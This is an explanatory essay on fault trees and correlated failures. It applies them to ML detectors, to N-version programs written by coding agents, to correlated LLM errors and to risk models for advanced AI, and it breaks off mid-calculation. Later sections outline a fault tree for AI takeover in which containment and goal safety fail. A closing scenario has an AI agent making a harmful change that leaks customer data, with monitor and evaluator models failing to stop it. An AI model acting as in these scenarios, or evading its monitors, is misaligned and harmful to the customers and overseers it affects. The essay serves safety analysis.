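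An analyst who knows about the glare can give it a separate branch in the tree, with its own probability of 0.01, which leaves the remaining misses much closer to independent. *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots that use a vision-language model to interpret their surroundings. It sets aside part of the permitted risk for the worst contexts, in which the model cannot make safe detections, and uses conservative figures elsewhere to allow for correlation over time. This approach handles only the conditions that somebody has identified, so any other condition shared between images will still make their misses correlated.

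### How much testing a small probability takes

Pai also works out how many images are needed to measure the network's miss rate. A general result called Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of independent samples, n, that keeps the measured rate within ε of the true rate, except with probability δ:

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets δ at 0.001 and ε at 0.012, half the gap between 0.1 and 0.124. These values require 26,393 images, and halving ε would quadruple that number. The inequality holds for any distribution of inputs, so it requires more images than necessary. Pai suggests a normal approximation as an alternative, which would need about 6,800 images for a miss rate near 0.1.

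For either calculation, the images must be independent and representative of real use. Twelve images of each of 2,200 signs would add up to the right number but contain less information than the same number of independent images. With a correlation of 0.1, twelve images of one sign give about as precise an estimate of the average miss rate as six independent images. Even a perfect measurement of that rate would not show how the misses cluster.

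The direct method is to test the detector on whole encounters and count the signs it fails to confirm. If its failure probability is p, it passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n, so after n tests without a failure, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure probability is below about 3/n. Meeting the limit of 0.0002 requires 15,000 encounters without a failure, or 7,500 flights with two signs each. If the detector fails once, the required number of encounters rises to about 23,700.

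These encounters have to be independent of one another as well. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, examine what happens if they are not. They use a model with two quantities, the failure probability x and the probability r that one failure is followed by another. The probability of passing n tests is

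(1 − x) · (1 − (1 − r)x / (1 − x))ⁿ⁻¹

A detector whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has an x of 0.0002. If the tests are independent, it has a 5% chance of passing all 15,000. The chance rises to 22% if half of its failures are followed by another failure, and to 74% if nine in ten are. When r is 1, the formula reduces to 1 − x, so the detector has a 99.98% chance of passing, however many tests there are. Testers could come close to this last case by recording all their encounters at one airport in one dry week.

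Salako and Zhao also show that a long run of successes can lower a cautious assessor's confidence. They consider assessors who think there is a 5% chance that the test results are positively correlated. Under the most pessimistic interpretation of that doubt, confidence in the system rises at first and then falls towards zero. After enough perfect results, tests that are too easy, or a checking program that overlooks failures, would explain the record better than any plausible level of reliability. The effect disappears if the assessor can rule out positive correlation, so evidence that the tests are varied may be more useful than additional tests.

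All this is expensive but possible for a limit of 0.0002. The classic arguments that testing cannot establish software reliability concern much smaller probabilities. Aviation requires some critical equipment to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would then have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years, so the requirement is not excessive. But Butler and Finelli show that a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight fails once in 10¹⁰ hours on average. Seeing one failure would take over a million years with a single test unit, and 114 years with 10,000.

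Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar conclusion by asking what a tester should believe after t₀ hours without a failure. If the tester began with no opinion about the software, the probability of surviving another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If a tester has no strong evidence from elsewhere, 1,000 hours of operation without failure support an even chance of another 1,000. The tester would need to see a billion failure-free hours to expect an even chance of a billion more. Strong evidence from elsewhere can justify predicting a longer period, but then most of the confidence comes from that evidence. In one example, a tester with 1,000 hours of testing can claim a median time to failure of a million hours only by essentially believing it from the start.

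The argument still fails if programmers fix faults as they appear. Butler and Finelli describe a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 as programmers removed its first six bugs. They extend the trend to the level needed for flight control and estimate that finding the last bug that must be removed would take 340,000 years. They assume that each repair leaves the rest of the program as good as before. That assumption is doubtful for ordinary software, where Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can do unlimited damage. It is even harder to justify for a network, because retraining it on the images it missed can change every weight, and the 15,000 successful encounters tested the old weights.

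Khlaaf's objection that engineers cannot measure software failures as if they were random is therefore strong for a limit of one in a billion but much weaker for the sign detector. Looking back at the debate in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) denied that they had ever set a fixed numerical limit. What testers can show depends on the system and the evidence. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, likewise argues that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all.

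Cheap computing has also made very long simulated tests possible since 1993. Littlewood and Strigini note that this shifts the doubt to the test equipment and to the program that decides whether each answer was right. For a sign detector, the simulated images add further doubt, because a million rendered signs are weak evidence of how it performs in glare if the renderer draws glare badly.

### When the inputs change

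These figures depend on the detector meeting the same mix of conditions in service as in testing. The counting rule makes the sign detector unusually sensitive to a change in those conditions. Suppose heavy rain doubles the miss rate from 0.1 to 0.2, and the images are otherwise independent. The probability of seven or more misses rises from 0.00005 to 0.0039, nearly eighty times as high. If 5% of taxi operations take place in such rain, the overall failure probability is 0.95 × 0.00005 + 0.05 × 0.0039, or about 0.00024, which is over the limit. The average miss rate rises only from 0.1 to 0.105, and anyone who put that average into the binomial formula would get 0.00007 and conclude that the detector was still within the limit.

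Pai recommends describing the intended operating conditions carefully and stating how long the analyst expects the mix of inputs to stay stable. The miss rate is constant only for that period. Alternatively, a Bayesian network can update the miss rate while the product is running. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which ones directly influence which others. It is not a neural network. Each quantity has a table of its probabilities for every combination of values of the quantities that influence it. When the product observes one quantity, it uses the rules of probability to update the probabilities of the others.

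For example, suppose 1% of images are unusual, and the detector misses the object in 30% of unusual images and 0.1% of ordinary ones. A fixed entry in a fault tree would be 0.01 × 0.3 + 0.99 × 0.001, or about 0.004. Now add a monitor that gives a warning for 90% of unusual images and 5% of ordinary ones. Out of 10,000 images, it would give 90 correct warnings and 495 false ones. An image with a warning then has a 15% chance of being unusual, and the probability of a miss rises to 0.047. Without a warning, it falls to 0.0013. A car could slow down after a warning and drive normally otherwise.

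*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated version of this idea built at the University of Hull. The example is a platoon, a line of automated vehicles that follow a leader at close range, and a neural network that reads speed limit signs. A monitor called SafeML measures how much the colours in each new image differ from those in the training images of the sign the network reports. It then uses repeated resampling to estimate the probability that a difference that large would arise by chance, and marks the reading as unreliable if that probability is below 0.01.

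The warning goes into a Bayesian network together with the vehicle's speed, the gap to the next vehicle and the quality of the sensors. The output is a probability for each of six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure", for which the recommended response is a more cautious driving mode. In these three cases the vehicle was travelling at 40 km/h:

| Sign | Network's reading | SafeML warning | P(fully safe) | P(critical ML failure) |
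|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 120 | Yes | 0.024 | 0.541 |
| 80 | 80 | Yes | 0.024 | 0.541 |
| 70 | 70 | No | 0.425 | 0.041 |

The warning makes "critical ML failure" the most likely state even though speed and distance look normal. The first two rows are identical because the system receives the same evidence in both cases and cannot determine which reading is correct. Arshadizadeh and colleagues regard the false alarm in the second row as harmless because the vehicle only becomes more cautious. That is reasonable for an occasional alarm, but frequent ones would keep the platoon in its fallback mode. They tested the monitor mainly on signs the network had misread, so their results do not show how often it would give a warning on an ordinary drive.

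The rule for giving a warning is also unclear. The paper's formula gives a warning if any of the three colour channels has an unusual result, but one sentence in the text requires all three to have one. If the channels were independent, the first rule would flag about 3% of ordinary images and the second would flag one in a million. Real colour channels are strongly correlated, so the two rates would be closer together.

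A more basic limitation is that SafeML detects unusual colours rather than errors. A network may read a dark image correctly, or misread a sign whose colours are typical. Arshadizadeh and colleagues report that the monitor misses some unreliable readings. In such a case, the Bayesian network would lower its risk estimate even though the sign reader was wrong.

The updated probability also depends on conditional probabilities whose source the paper does not state. The figure of 0.541 therefore illustrates the calculation better than it estimates the chance of a failure. In the worked example, raising the assumed miss rate on unusual images from 30% to 60% would double the probability of a miss after a warning, from 0.047 to 0.093. Only tests on unusual images could show which miss rate is right. Because these make up 1% of the total, a tester would have to collect about 100,000 ordinary recordings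 to find 1,000 of them.

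## When several models fail together

If one model is wrong too often, a designer can add a second and arrange for the product to fail only when both are wrong. The two events then go under an AND gate in the fault tree, like the failures of the two pumps. Here the answers come from two different networks, whereas the twelve images of a runway sign all went through the same one. Two detectors that each miss one pedestrian in a thousand will together miss one in a million only if the second detector does as well as usual on the pedestrians that the first one misses.

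### A shared cause in the cooling circuit

When an analyst knows of a cause that stops both pumps, such as the failure of the power supply S, it can have its own event in the tree. But two pumps of the same make may also share a bad batch of bearings, a flooded room or a careless maintenance crew, and nobody can list every such cause. Engineers often cover the rest with a beta factor, β, which is the fraction of each pump's failures that come from a cause that stops the other pump too. Suppose β is 0.1 and each pump still has a total failure probability of 0.001. Then:

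A shared cause stops both pumps: 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001

Both pumps fail separately: (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.00000081

Loss of cooling: 0.00001 + 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.00011

This is ten times the earlier figure of 0.000011. The second pump now reduces the risk by a factor of about nine instead of ninety. A third identical pump would lower the risk by less than 1%, because the shared cause would stop that pump too. Even a β of 0.01 would nearly double the earlier figure, to 0.000021.

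An analyst can estimate β for pumps from the records of similar plants. Two copies of the same network that receive the same image have a β of 1, because they make the same mistakes. Two different networks usually have a β between 0 and 1, but a new pair has no service records from which to estimate it.

### Why separate development is not enough

Software engineers hoped that separate development would keep β close to zero. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without talking to each other, and the system runs all the versions and takes a majority vote. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, provided a way to analyse coinciding errors among the versions. Their key idea was that some inputs are harder than others, which *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* calls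 the first major breakthrough in modelling diversity between versions.

Among all the programs that teams might write from the specification, let θ(x) be the share that fail on input x. A randomly chosen program fails on x with probability θ(x), and its overall failure probability is the average of θ over the inputs that occur in use, written E[θ].

Now choose two programs from teams that had no contact. For a given input, their failures are independent, so both fail with probability θ(x)². But both programs receive the same input, so the averaging has to come after the squaring:

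P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ)

The first term is the product of the two failure probabilities. The second is the variance of the difficulty across inputs, which is zero only if all inputs are equally hard. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even though the teams worked separately.

In the next table, 1% of inputs are hard and no program fails on the rest. The rows differ in how many programs fail on a hard input.

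| Share of programs that fail on a hard input | One program fails | Both of two fail, if independent | Both of two fail, in fact | Majority of three fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.002 | 0.000004 | 0.0004 | 0.00104 |
| 50% | 0.005 | 0.000025 | 0.0025 | 0.005 |
| 80% | 0.008 | 0.000064 | 0.0064 | 0.00896 |

In every row, the two programs are 100 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. If one program has failed, the input must be a hard one, so the second program's chance of failing is 20%, 50% or 80%, depending on the row, rather than under 1%.

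As the last column shows, when half of all programs fail on a hard input, a majority vote of three fails exactly as often as one program. When 80% fail, the vote is less reliable than a single program because the majority is usually wrong on hard inputs.

Littlewood and Miller extended the model to teams that have to use different methods, which is known as forced diversity. Each method then has its own difficulty function, θ_A or θ_B, and the result becomes

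P(both fail) = E[θ_A] · E[θ_B] + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

The covariance, unlike the variance, can be negative. Suppose that 1% of inputs are hard for each method, and that half of the method's programs fail on them. If the same inputs are hard for both methods, the probability of joint failure is 0.0025, as before. If no input is hard for both, the probability is zero, which is lower than under independence. The independent figure of 0.000025 is correct only if 1% of the inputs that are hard for one method are also hard for the other.

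A pedestrian detector that uses an ordinary camera and one that uses a thermal camera might have few failures in common. Darkness causes problems for the first, and a road as warm as a human body causes problems for the second. But if neither development team thought of a person in a wheelchair as a pedestrian, both detectors may miss people in wheelchairs.

Forced diversity is a reasonable choice when nobody knows which method is better. Because (θ_A − θ_B)² is never negative, 2θ_Aθ_B is at most θ_A² + θ_B². One program from each method is therefore at least as good, on average, as two programs from a single method picked by coin toss. A mixed pair may still be worse than two programs from the better method.

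*The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. For example, if two teams fix their detectors using the same set of missed images, the remaining errors may be mostly ones that those images did not reveal in either detector.

### Programs written by people and by coding agents

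John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Students at two universities worked separately to write 27 versions of the Launch Interceptor Program, which uses radar points to decide whether to launch a missile at an incoming threat. Each version had to pass 200 tests to be included. On a million random inputs, the versions failed together significantly more often than independence predicted. A later analysis traced most of the coincident failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in the geometry.

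*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with programs that AI coding agents wrote from the original specification. The 69 attempts used combinations of 23 language models, five agent systems and three programming languages, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the 200 tests. Of these, 27 made no mistakes on a million random inputs, while the worst failed on 10,469. At least two programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently.

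This comparison understates the dependence, because an input counts once whether two or twenty programs fail on it. The published counts are consistent with each other if 18 of the programs fail on the same 419 inputs and two others share ten more. In that case, a randomly chosen pair fails together on about 57 inputs in a million, compared with about 0.1 if failures were independent. An average program fails on 387 inputs, so this corresponds to a β of about 0.15.

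The most common mistake was in deciding whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but the smallest circle that contains them can be much smaller. For example, a circle of radius 5 contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but the circle through all three has a radius of 13. If the maximum radius is 6, a program with this mistake wrongly reports that the points do not fit. The mistake appeared in programs in all three languages and from several agent systems.

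Ron and colleagues attribute most of the errors to weaknesses in the specification. The circle rule seems difficult rather than ambiguous, but their explanation does fit a smaller group of failures, in which the specification allows two ways to measure an angle that can give different answers in very close cases.

Despite the shared failures, voting in threes reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. The reconstruction above also shows where this gain came from:

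| Source of failures | Average for one program | Average for a vote of three |
|---|---|---|
| The 419 shared inputs | 157 | 131 |
| All other inputs | 230 | Less than 0.1 |
| **Total** | **387** | **131** |

Voting almost eliminates the failures that only one or two programs have, but it does little about those that 18 share. About four fifths of the improvement comes from outvoting a single bad program. Ron and colleagues see their results as the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful. The results do show that voting protects against an unlucky choice of program, but anyone who could run the million tests could use one of the 27 programs that passed them all. The inputs were also uniformly random, so the failure counts do not predict how often the programs would fail on real radar data.

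*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) covers a much wider range of tasks. Twelve models wrote programs for 224 contest problems in five programming languages, with three styles of prompt. The researchers discarded programs that failed three basic tests and measured how often a majority vote of the rest passed every remaining test for a problem. They compared the gain from voting with the gain expected if each program's failures fell on random tests.

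Suppose three programs each fail three of 30 tests. If their failures were random, a majority vote would pass any one test with probability 0.972, and all 30 with probability 0.972³⁰, or about 0.43. If all three programs failed the same three tests, the vote would never pass all 30.

| Programs in the vote | Fraction of the independent gain achieved | The same, with all programs from one model |
|---|---|---|
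| 3 | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| 5 | 0.44 | 0.24 |

With five programs, average reliability rose from 0.88 to 0.91, whereas independent failures would have raised it to roughly 0.95. Using different models helped most, and changing the programming language helped a little. Changing the prompt made almost no difference, even though one of the three styles asked for unconventional solutions. No combination beat the best single model. The best pair reached 0.97, while one of its members, GPT-OSS, reached 0.98 alone.

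Some tests of a problem are harder than others, but the comparison assumes they are all equally hard. By Eckhardt and Lee's argument, even models with nothing in common would therefore fall short of the independent gain, so the 0.44 doesn't show that the models learned their mistakes from the same source. This hardly matters for a fault tree, because the top event depends on how often the programs fail together, not why.

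The researchers also read roughly 650 of the faulty programs. On one problem, 34 programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most had the same flaw. They used totals, such as the size of the grid, to judge whether values on it were connected, without checking the layout. An analyst who compared only the test results could easily have mistaken these for unrelated faults. The twelve models did not include the largest frontier systems, and the stronger models among the twelve generally had more distinctive failures.

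### Answers from several models

Both studies tested programs that models had written, not the models' own answers. Engineers can read a program that an agent has written, test it and correct the circle rule. A pedestrian detector or a chatbot gives each answer directly, so studies of models' answers are more relevant to these systems.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. When two models on the Helm leaderboard were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random among the three wrong options. On the other, which covered 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

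These percentages don't measure how often both models are wrong, which is what an analyst needs for an AND gate. They do matter for voting. If two of five models give the right answer, it wins with two votes when the other three choose different wrong options, but loses when all three choose the same one.

More accurate models agreed more often on their wrong answers, even when they came from different companies. Part of this may come from mistakes in the answer key, because two models that both give the true answer would be counted as making the same error when the key is wrong. But if the pattern is real, the failures that feed an AND gate will become less likely and more correlated as models improve.

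In the same study, up to 20 simulated firms each ranked job applicants and interviewed the top quarter. This is an AND gate with one input per firm, because an applicant was shut out only if every firm rejected them. With random rankings, 0.75²⁰, or 0.3%, of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 firms. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of these shared rejections are legitimate because the applicants lack the skills for the job, so an analyst would need to know which ones were mistakes.

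In *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Tieman and Markou (2026) looked for a way to pick models that are less likely to fail together. They collected answers to open-ended prompts from 38 models and measured how much space a file compression program saved by compressing two models' answers together. After correcting for how often each character occurs, a small saving suggests that the two models write differently. They then measured how often the same pairs gave matching wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is the maximum possible.

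The score was 0.167 for the most similar pairs and 0.086 for the most different. Choosing dissimilar models may therefore halve the excess shared errors, though even the most different pairs shared more errors than chance would explain. The rank correlation was fairly weak (about −0.2 after allowing for ability and similarity of meaning), but it was negative on all ten benchmarks.

A test of legal knowledge shows how shared errors affect a vote among many models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each.

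| | Share correct |
|---|---|
| Average model | 0.746 |
| Majority vote of all 15 | 0.843 |
| Best model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 0.905 |
| At least one of the 15 models | 0.984 |

Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting does not help. This is true for anyone who already knows which model is best, since four of the models did better than the vote. But the vote adds almost ten percentage points for someone who would otherwise pick a model at random. If the errors were independent, the vote would have reached at least 0.98, so it achieved about two fifths of the gain that independence would have given. The contest programs had a similar result, though against a different baseline.

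All 15 models were wrong on five questions, or 1.6% of the total. If their failures were independent, multiplying their error rates would give a joint failure rate of about one in three billion. Some of the five questions were unfair. One relied on a government resolution that the models did not receive, and another was ambiguous. But even if only one was fair, the joint failure rate was still about ten million times the calculated one. The unfair questions also matter to a safety analysis, because missing information is a common cause of failure that extra models cannot remove.

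The models in that test answered each question once. Another common arrangement asks the same model many times and averages the answers. Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026), in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, tested this on Fermi problems, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They collected 2.51 million answers to 529 questions from 15 openly available models and measured each error in powers of ten. They divide the error into three parts:

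error = the model's overall bias + its usual error on this question + the variation of this answer

Averaging reduces only the third part. If the true figure is a million and a model's answers are scattered around 10,000, the average of 30 answers will settle near 10,000. For the typical model, differences between questions in the second part accounted for 90.6% of the variance, which gives

Effective number of independent answers = 30 / (1 + 29 × 0.906) ≈ 1.1

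Teams of 30 reduced the error by a median of 1.7%, even though teammates' errors on any single question were practically uncorrelated. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been between 74% and 79%. This pattern matches Eckhardt and Lee's model, in which versions fail independently on any one input but still fail together overall.

Letting the teammates discuss their answers did not help much either. Two rounds of revision reduced the spread of answers within a team of five by 93% but left the error specific to each question almost unchanged. Agreement after a discussion is therefore weak evidence that an answer is right. Mixing five models of similar accuracy reduced the error by 6.6% compared with the models' own teams, but none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than a team of the most accurate model. The models had at most 72 billion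 parameters and ran with their reasoning modes switched off, so the size of the effect may differ for current frontier models.

### What holds without independence

The cut sets do not depend on whether failures are independent. {P1, P2} is a minimal cut set of the cooling circuit whether the pumps fail independently or always together. Likewise, if a car brakes whenever either of two detectors reports a pedestrian, it fails to brake only if both miss the pedestrian, assuming the rest of the car works.

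Some arithmetic also remains valid. Two events cannot happen together more often than the less likely of them happens at all, and the rare-event approximation still never gives too low a probability. So, whatever the dependence:

P(A and B) ≤ the smaller of P(A) and P(B)

P(A or B) ≤ P(A) + P(B)

For the cooling circuit, the first rule gives a probability of at most 0.001 that both pumps fail. Adding the valve's failure probability of 0.00001 gives at most 0.00101 for loss of cooling. The probability is at least 0.00001, because the valve alone can cause loss of cooling. Without evidence about how the pump failures depend on each other, adding the second pump leaves the upper limit the same as for a circuit with one pump.

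For learned models, the two probabilities must refer to the same input distribution. The first rule also applies only to AND gates, not to majority votes. Suppose three models each fail on 1% of inputs. Models 1 and 2 both fail on one group containing 0.5% of inputs, models 2 and 3 on a separate 0.5%, and models 1 and 3 on a third 0.5%. The majority is then wrong on 1.5% of inputs, which is worse than any of the models alone. When three models have equal failure rates, a majority vote can fail at most 1.5 times as often as one model.

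An AND gate avoids this problem, but only where one correct answer is enough. That may be true for a braking car, which can brake whenever either detector reports a person. But the car will then have more false alarms, because either detector can cause one. If each gives a false alarm in one scene out of a thousand, the car may brake needlessly in up to two. This approach doesn't work for legal questions. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but a user with 15 conflicting answers cannot tell which one is correct.

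To claim more than these bounds allow, an analyst has to measure the dependence. The exact formula for an AND gate is

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B fails, given that A has failed)

The second factor comes from running detector B on the pedestrians that detector A missed. Suppose that in 100,000 encounters A misses 100 pedestrians and B also misses 100, and that 20 of these are the same people. B's failure probability is 0.001 overall and 0.2 once A has failed. The joint probability is therefore 0.0002, which is 200 times the product of the separate probabilities. The second detector is still worth having because it cuts the failure probability to a fifth of that of one detector, but if the failures were independent it would cut it to a thousandth.

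Fault tree methods can use such measurements. In *Next Generation Fault Tree Analysis Methods*, Andrews and Tolo convert the tree into a binary decision diagram, where each node branches on whether one component has failed. Each path through the diagram represents a different combination of failed and working components, so no two paths can occur together, and the system's failure probability is the sum of the probabilities of the paths that end in system failure. Dependence then matters only between events on the same path, where a joint probability from a separate model replaces the product of their individual probabilities.

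Their example is a plant with two pumps that share the load. Each fails at a rate of 0.00002 per hour normally and 0.005 per hour when it has to carry the whole load, and repairs take 24 hours on average. If crews can repair both pumps at once, both are out of service about 0.0058% of the time. Assuming that the pumps fail independently at the normal rate gives a figure 250 times lower.

The pumps affect each other through the load, so the analyst can calculate their joint failure from the rates of a single pump. Two detectors fail together because both receive the same difficult scenes, not because one affects the other, so the analyst needs joint results from tests on those scenes. If all 20 shared misses happened at night, doubling the share of night driving would double the joint failure probability from 0.0002 to 0.0004, with no change to either detector.

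## Fault trees for general-purpose AI systems

A pedestrian detector has one task, and testers can count the people it misses. A general-purpose AI system, such as a language model that writes software, browses the web and runs programs, has too many uses to test this way, and some of the disasters its developers want to prevent have never happened. Researchers have still built fault trees and related risk models for such systems. They had no part failures with known rates to use as basic events, so they chose other events and took many of their numbers from expert judgement.

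### A fault tree for an AI catastrophe

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for a global disaster caused by a superintelligence, an AI much more intelligent than people in every respect. In their scenario, people build a first AI that can improve itself, and its successors become powerful enough to take control of the world. The top event needs all six of these conditions:

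- Self-improvement can lead to superintelligence.
- Someone builds the first AI.
- Containment fails.
- Human attempts to give the AI safe goals fail.
- The AI does not make its own goals safe.
- Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

The basic events are lower in the tree. For example, people might try to make the AI's goals safe by mathematical proof, by training the AI while it improves itself, or in some other way. Each of these three approaches can fail in five ways, such as a wrong theory or a coding error, and each failure can happen before or during the self-improvement, so this branch has 30 basic events. Barrett and Baum gave them no probabilities because they considered the values too uncertain. They also added several branches labelled "other", which keep the logic complete but are hard to quantify.

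In some places, Barrett and Baum did not know which gate to draw. They list four measures that developers could build into the first AI, including safe goals, stable goals and openness to later training. If any one of these is enough for safety, safety fails only when all four fail, which calls for an AND gate, but if all four are necessary, a single failure is enough, which calls for an OR gate. If each measure fails half the time, independently of the others, the probability that safety fails is 0.06 with the AND gate and 0.94 with the OR gate. Barrett and Baum labelled the gate "AND/OR?" and suggested assigning a probability to each possibility. This is more honest than picking one. Because the two results are so far apart, better estimates of the four failures would be of little use until somebody works out which gate is correct.

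Their tree also has arrows from possible interventions to the events they could influence. A board that reviews risky research might affect every way of building the first AI, so a weak board would make several basic events more likely at once. Timing also makes events dependent, because building the AI earlier might make its self-improvement slower and easier to contain but would leave less time to work out safe goals.

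Anyone who assigns probabilities to the tree has to allow for dependence between the conditions. If each of the six conditions has a 50% chance and they are independent, the probability of the catastrophe is 1.6%. If the first has a 50% chance and each later one has an 80% chance once the earlier ones hold, its probability is 16%.

*Risk assessment at AGI companies* (Koessler and Schuett, 2023) reviews risk techniques from finance, aviation, nuclear power and biological laboratories for companies that want to build AI as capable as people. It recommends or encourages ten techniques, but not fault tree analysis or FMEA. It suggests that fault trees alone might be too simple, because they reduce complicated interactions to yes-or-no events in linear chains. This criticism is fair for feedback loops, such as companies cutting corners because their competitors do, but less fair for AND gates,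 which combine several chains.

Koessler and Schuett suggested collecting experts' forecasts in a structured way to estimate probabilities, and using cross-impact analysis, in which experts also judge how events are correlated, to account for dependence. They did not build a risk model of their own. They set aside methods designed for hardware reliability, but said companies should reconsider them if one AI system came to keep another in check. A product in which one model monitors another meets that condition.

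### From broken parts to steps towards harm

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, started from the difficulty that engineers cannot easily break a neural network into mechanical subcomponents. Probabilistic risk assessment, the wider method to which fault trees belong, estimates how likely and how severe accidents are by following the events that lead to them. In the adapted version, the basic events are steps on a path from something the AI can do to harm in the world. A simple path has three steps:

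P(harm) = P(the capability exists) × P(someone misuses it, given that it exists) × P(harm, given misuse)

The second and third factors are conditional, so the formula does not assume independence. Assessors still have to estimate these factors by choosing from nine likelihood bands, which run from at least 1 in 10 down to less than one in a trillion, and they record their evidence and assumptions. If testers got past a safety filter in 30% of their attempts, that would be partial evidence for the probability of one step. The bands avoid false precision, but multiplying the estimates compounds the uncertainty. If each of three steps has a probability between 0.01 and 0.1, the product could be anywhere from one in a million to one in a thousand.

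For each group of scenarios, the method reports the highest risk level instead of an average, so that mild scenarios cannot hide a serious one. The highest level doesn't show how many serious scenarios there are, but the method also produces a table that counts the scenarios at each level. The number matters because if ten scenarios each have a probability of 0.001, the chance that at least one occurs could be as high as 0.01. Wisakanto and colleagues suggest Bayesian networks for paths that overlap. They leave failures correlated across several AI systems to future research, and call this the most crucial need in estimating uncertainty.

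In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) aim to estimate risk in dollars or lives. They have tested their method mainly on cyberattacks that use AI. The basic events are the steps of an attack, and the model multiplies the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that every step succeeds, and the damage per successful attack. In an invented example, 100 groups each make five attempts a year. They get into a network with probability 0.5, then reach valuable data with probability 0.4, then extort money with probability 0.2. The expected number of successful attacks is 500 × 0.04 = 20 a year, which at $1 million each gives $20 million in yearly damage.

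Experts estimate a most likely value and a range for each quantity, first without AI and then with an AI that has a given score on a standard test. Because few people know both AI and cyberattacks, Murray and colleagues also try language models as estimators, after checking them against human experts. A computer then draws a value for each quantity from its range, multiplies the values, and repeats this many times to produce a spread of possible damages.

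This simulation accounts for dependence only if the computer draws related values together. Suppose an attack requires three steps, and the experts think each step has a success probability of either 0.2 or 0.6, with both equally likely. If the computer draws the three values separately, all three are high in one run out of eight, and the attack's average probability of success is 0.064. But a model that is good at one step is probably good at the others. If the values always rise and fall together, all three are high in half the runs, and the average is 0.112.

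*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that most current models assume their quantities are independent, and that this is rarely justified. The criticism carries weight because Murray and Wisakanto co-wrote the paper. Models assume independence partly because accounting for correlations takes a lot of work. Five quantities have ten pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities have 45.

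A Bayesian network can represent these links, but its probability tables grow quickly. An event that depends on ten yes-or-no conditions needs a probability for each of 1,024 combinations. The standard version also cannot represent feedback, such as defenders improving because attackers have. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* lists the copula as another option. A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into one with a chosen pattern of dependence, but the right pattern is hard to choose.

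### The case for building these models

A company that releases an AI system has judged the risk acceptable, even if nobody wrote down the reasons. A risk model lets others criticize those reasons. The model can be useful even without numbers, as the "AND/OR?" gate illustrates, because two experts who agree on every probability may still disagree about whether one safety measure is enough.

Adding numbers to a model also makes it possible to see which estimates matter. In the cyberattack example, doubling the success rate of extortion from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the damage to $40 million, while raising the chance of getting in from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only $4 million. If an AI could plausibly cause either increase, testers should look at extortion first. Murray and colleagues add that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the actual damage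 does not change, the discrepancy has to be explained.

These benefits depend on the model including the right events. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) considered fault trees, event trees and FMEA but chose other methods. One of the chosen methods is used to find hazards that build up through ordinary variation in how people work, without any distinct failure. For example, staff who approve an AI's actions may read each one a little less carefully after months without trouble. This would be hard to represent as a basic event because no single approval is clearly the one that failed.

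### Three safeguards

Suppose a company uses an AI agent to maintain its software, and the agent sometimes could make a harmful change, such as installing a program that leaks customer data. There are three safeguards. The agent's training should make it avoid the change. A second model, the monitor, reads each action before it runs and can block it. A third model, the evaluator, checks the finished work before it goes live. The change harms customers only if all three safeguards fail, so the fault tree joins the three failures with an AND gate.

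Each safeguard by itself fails at 10% of these opportunities. If the failures are independent, the probability that all three fail is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001

Now suppose that each later safeguard fails half the time once those before it have failed. Then the probability is

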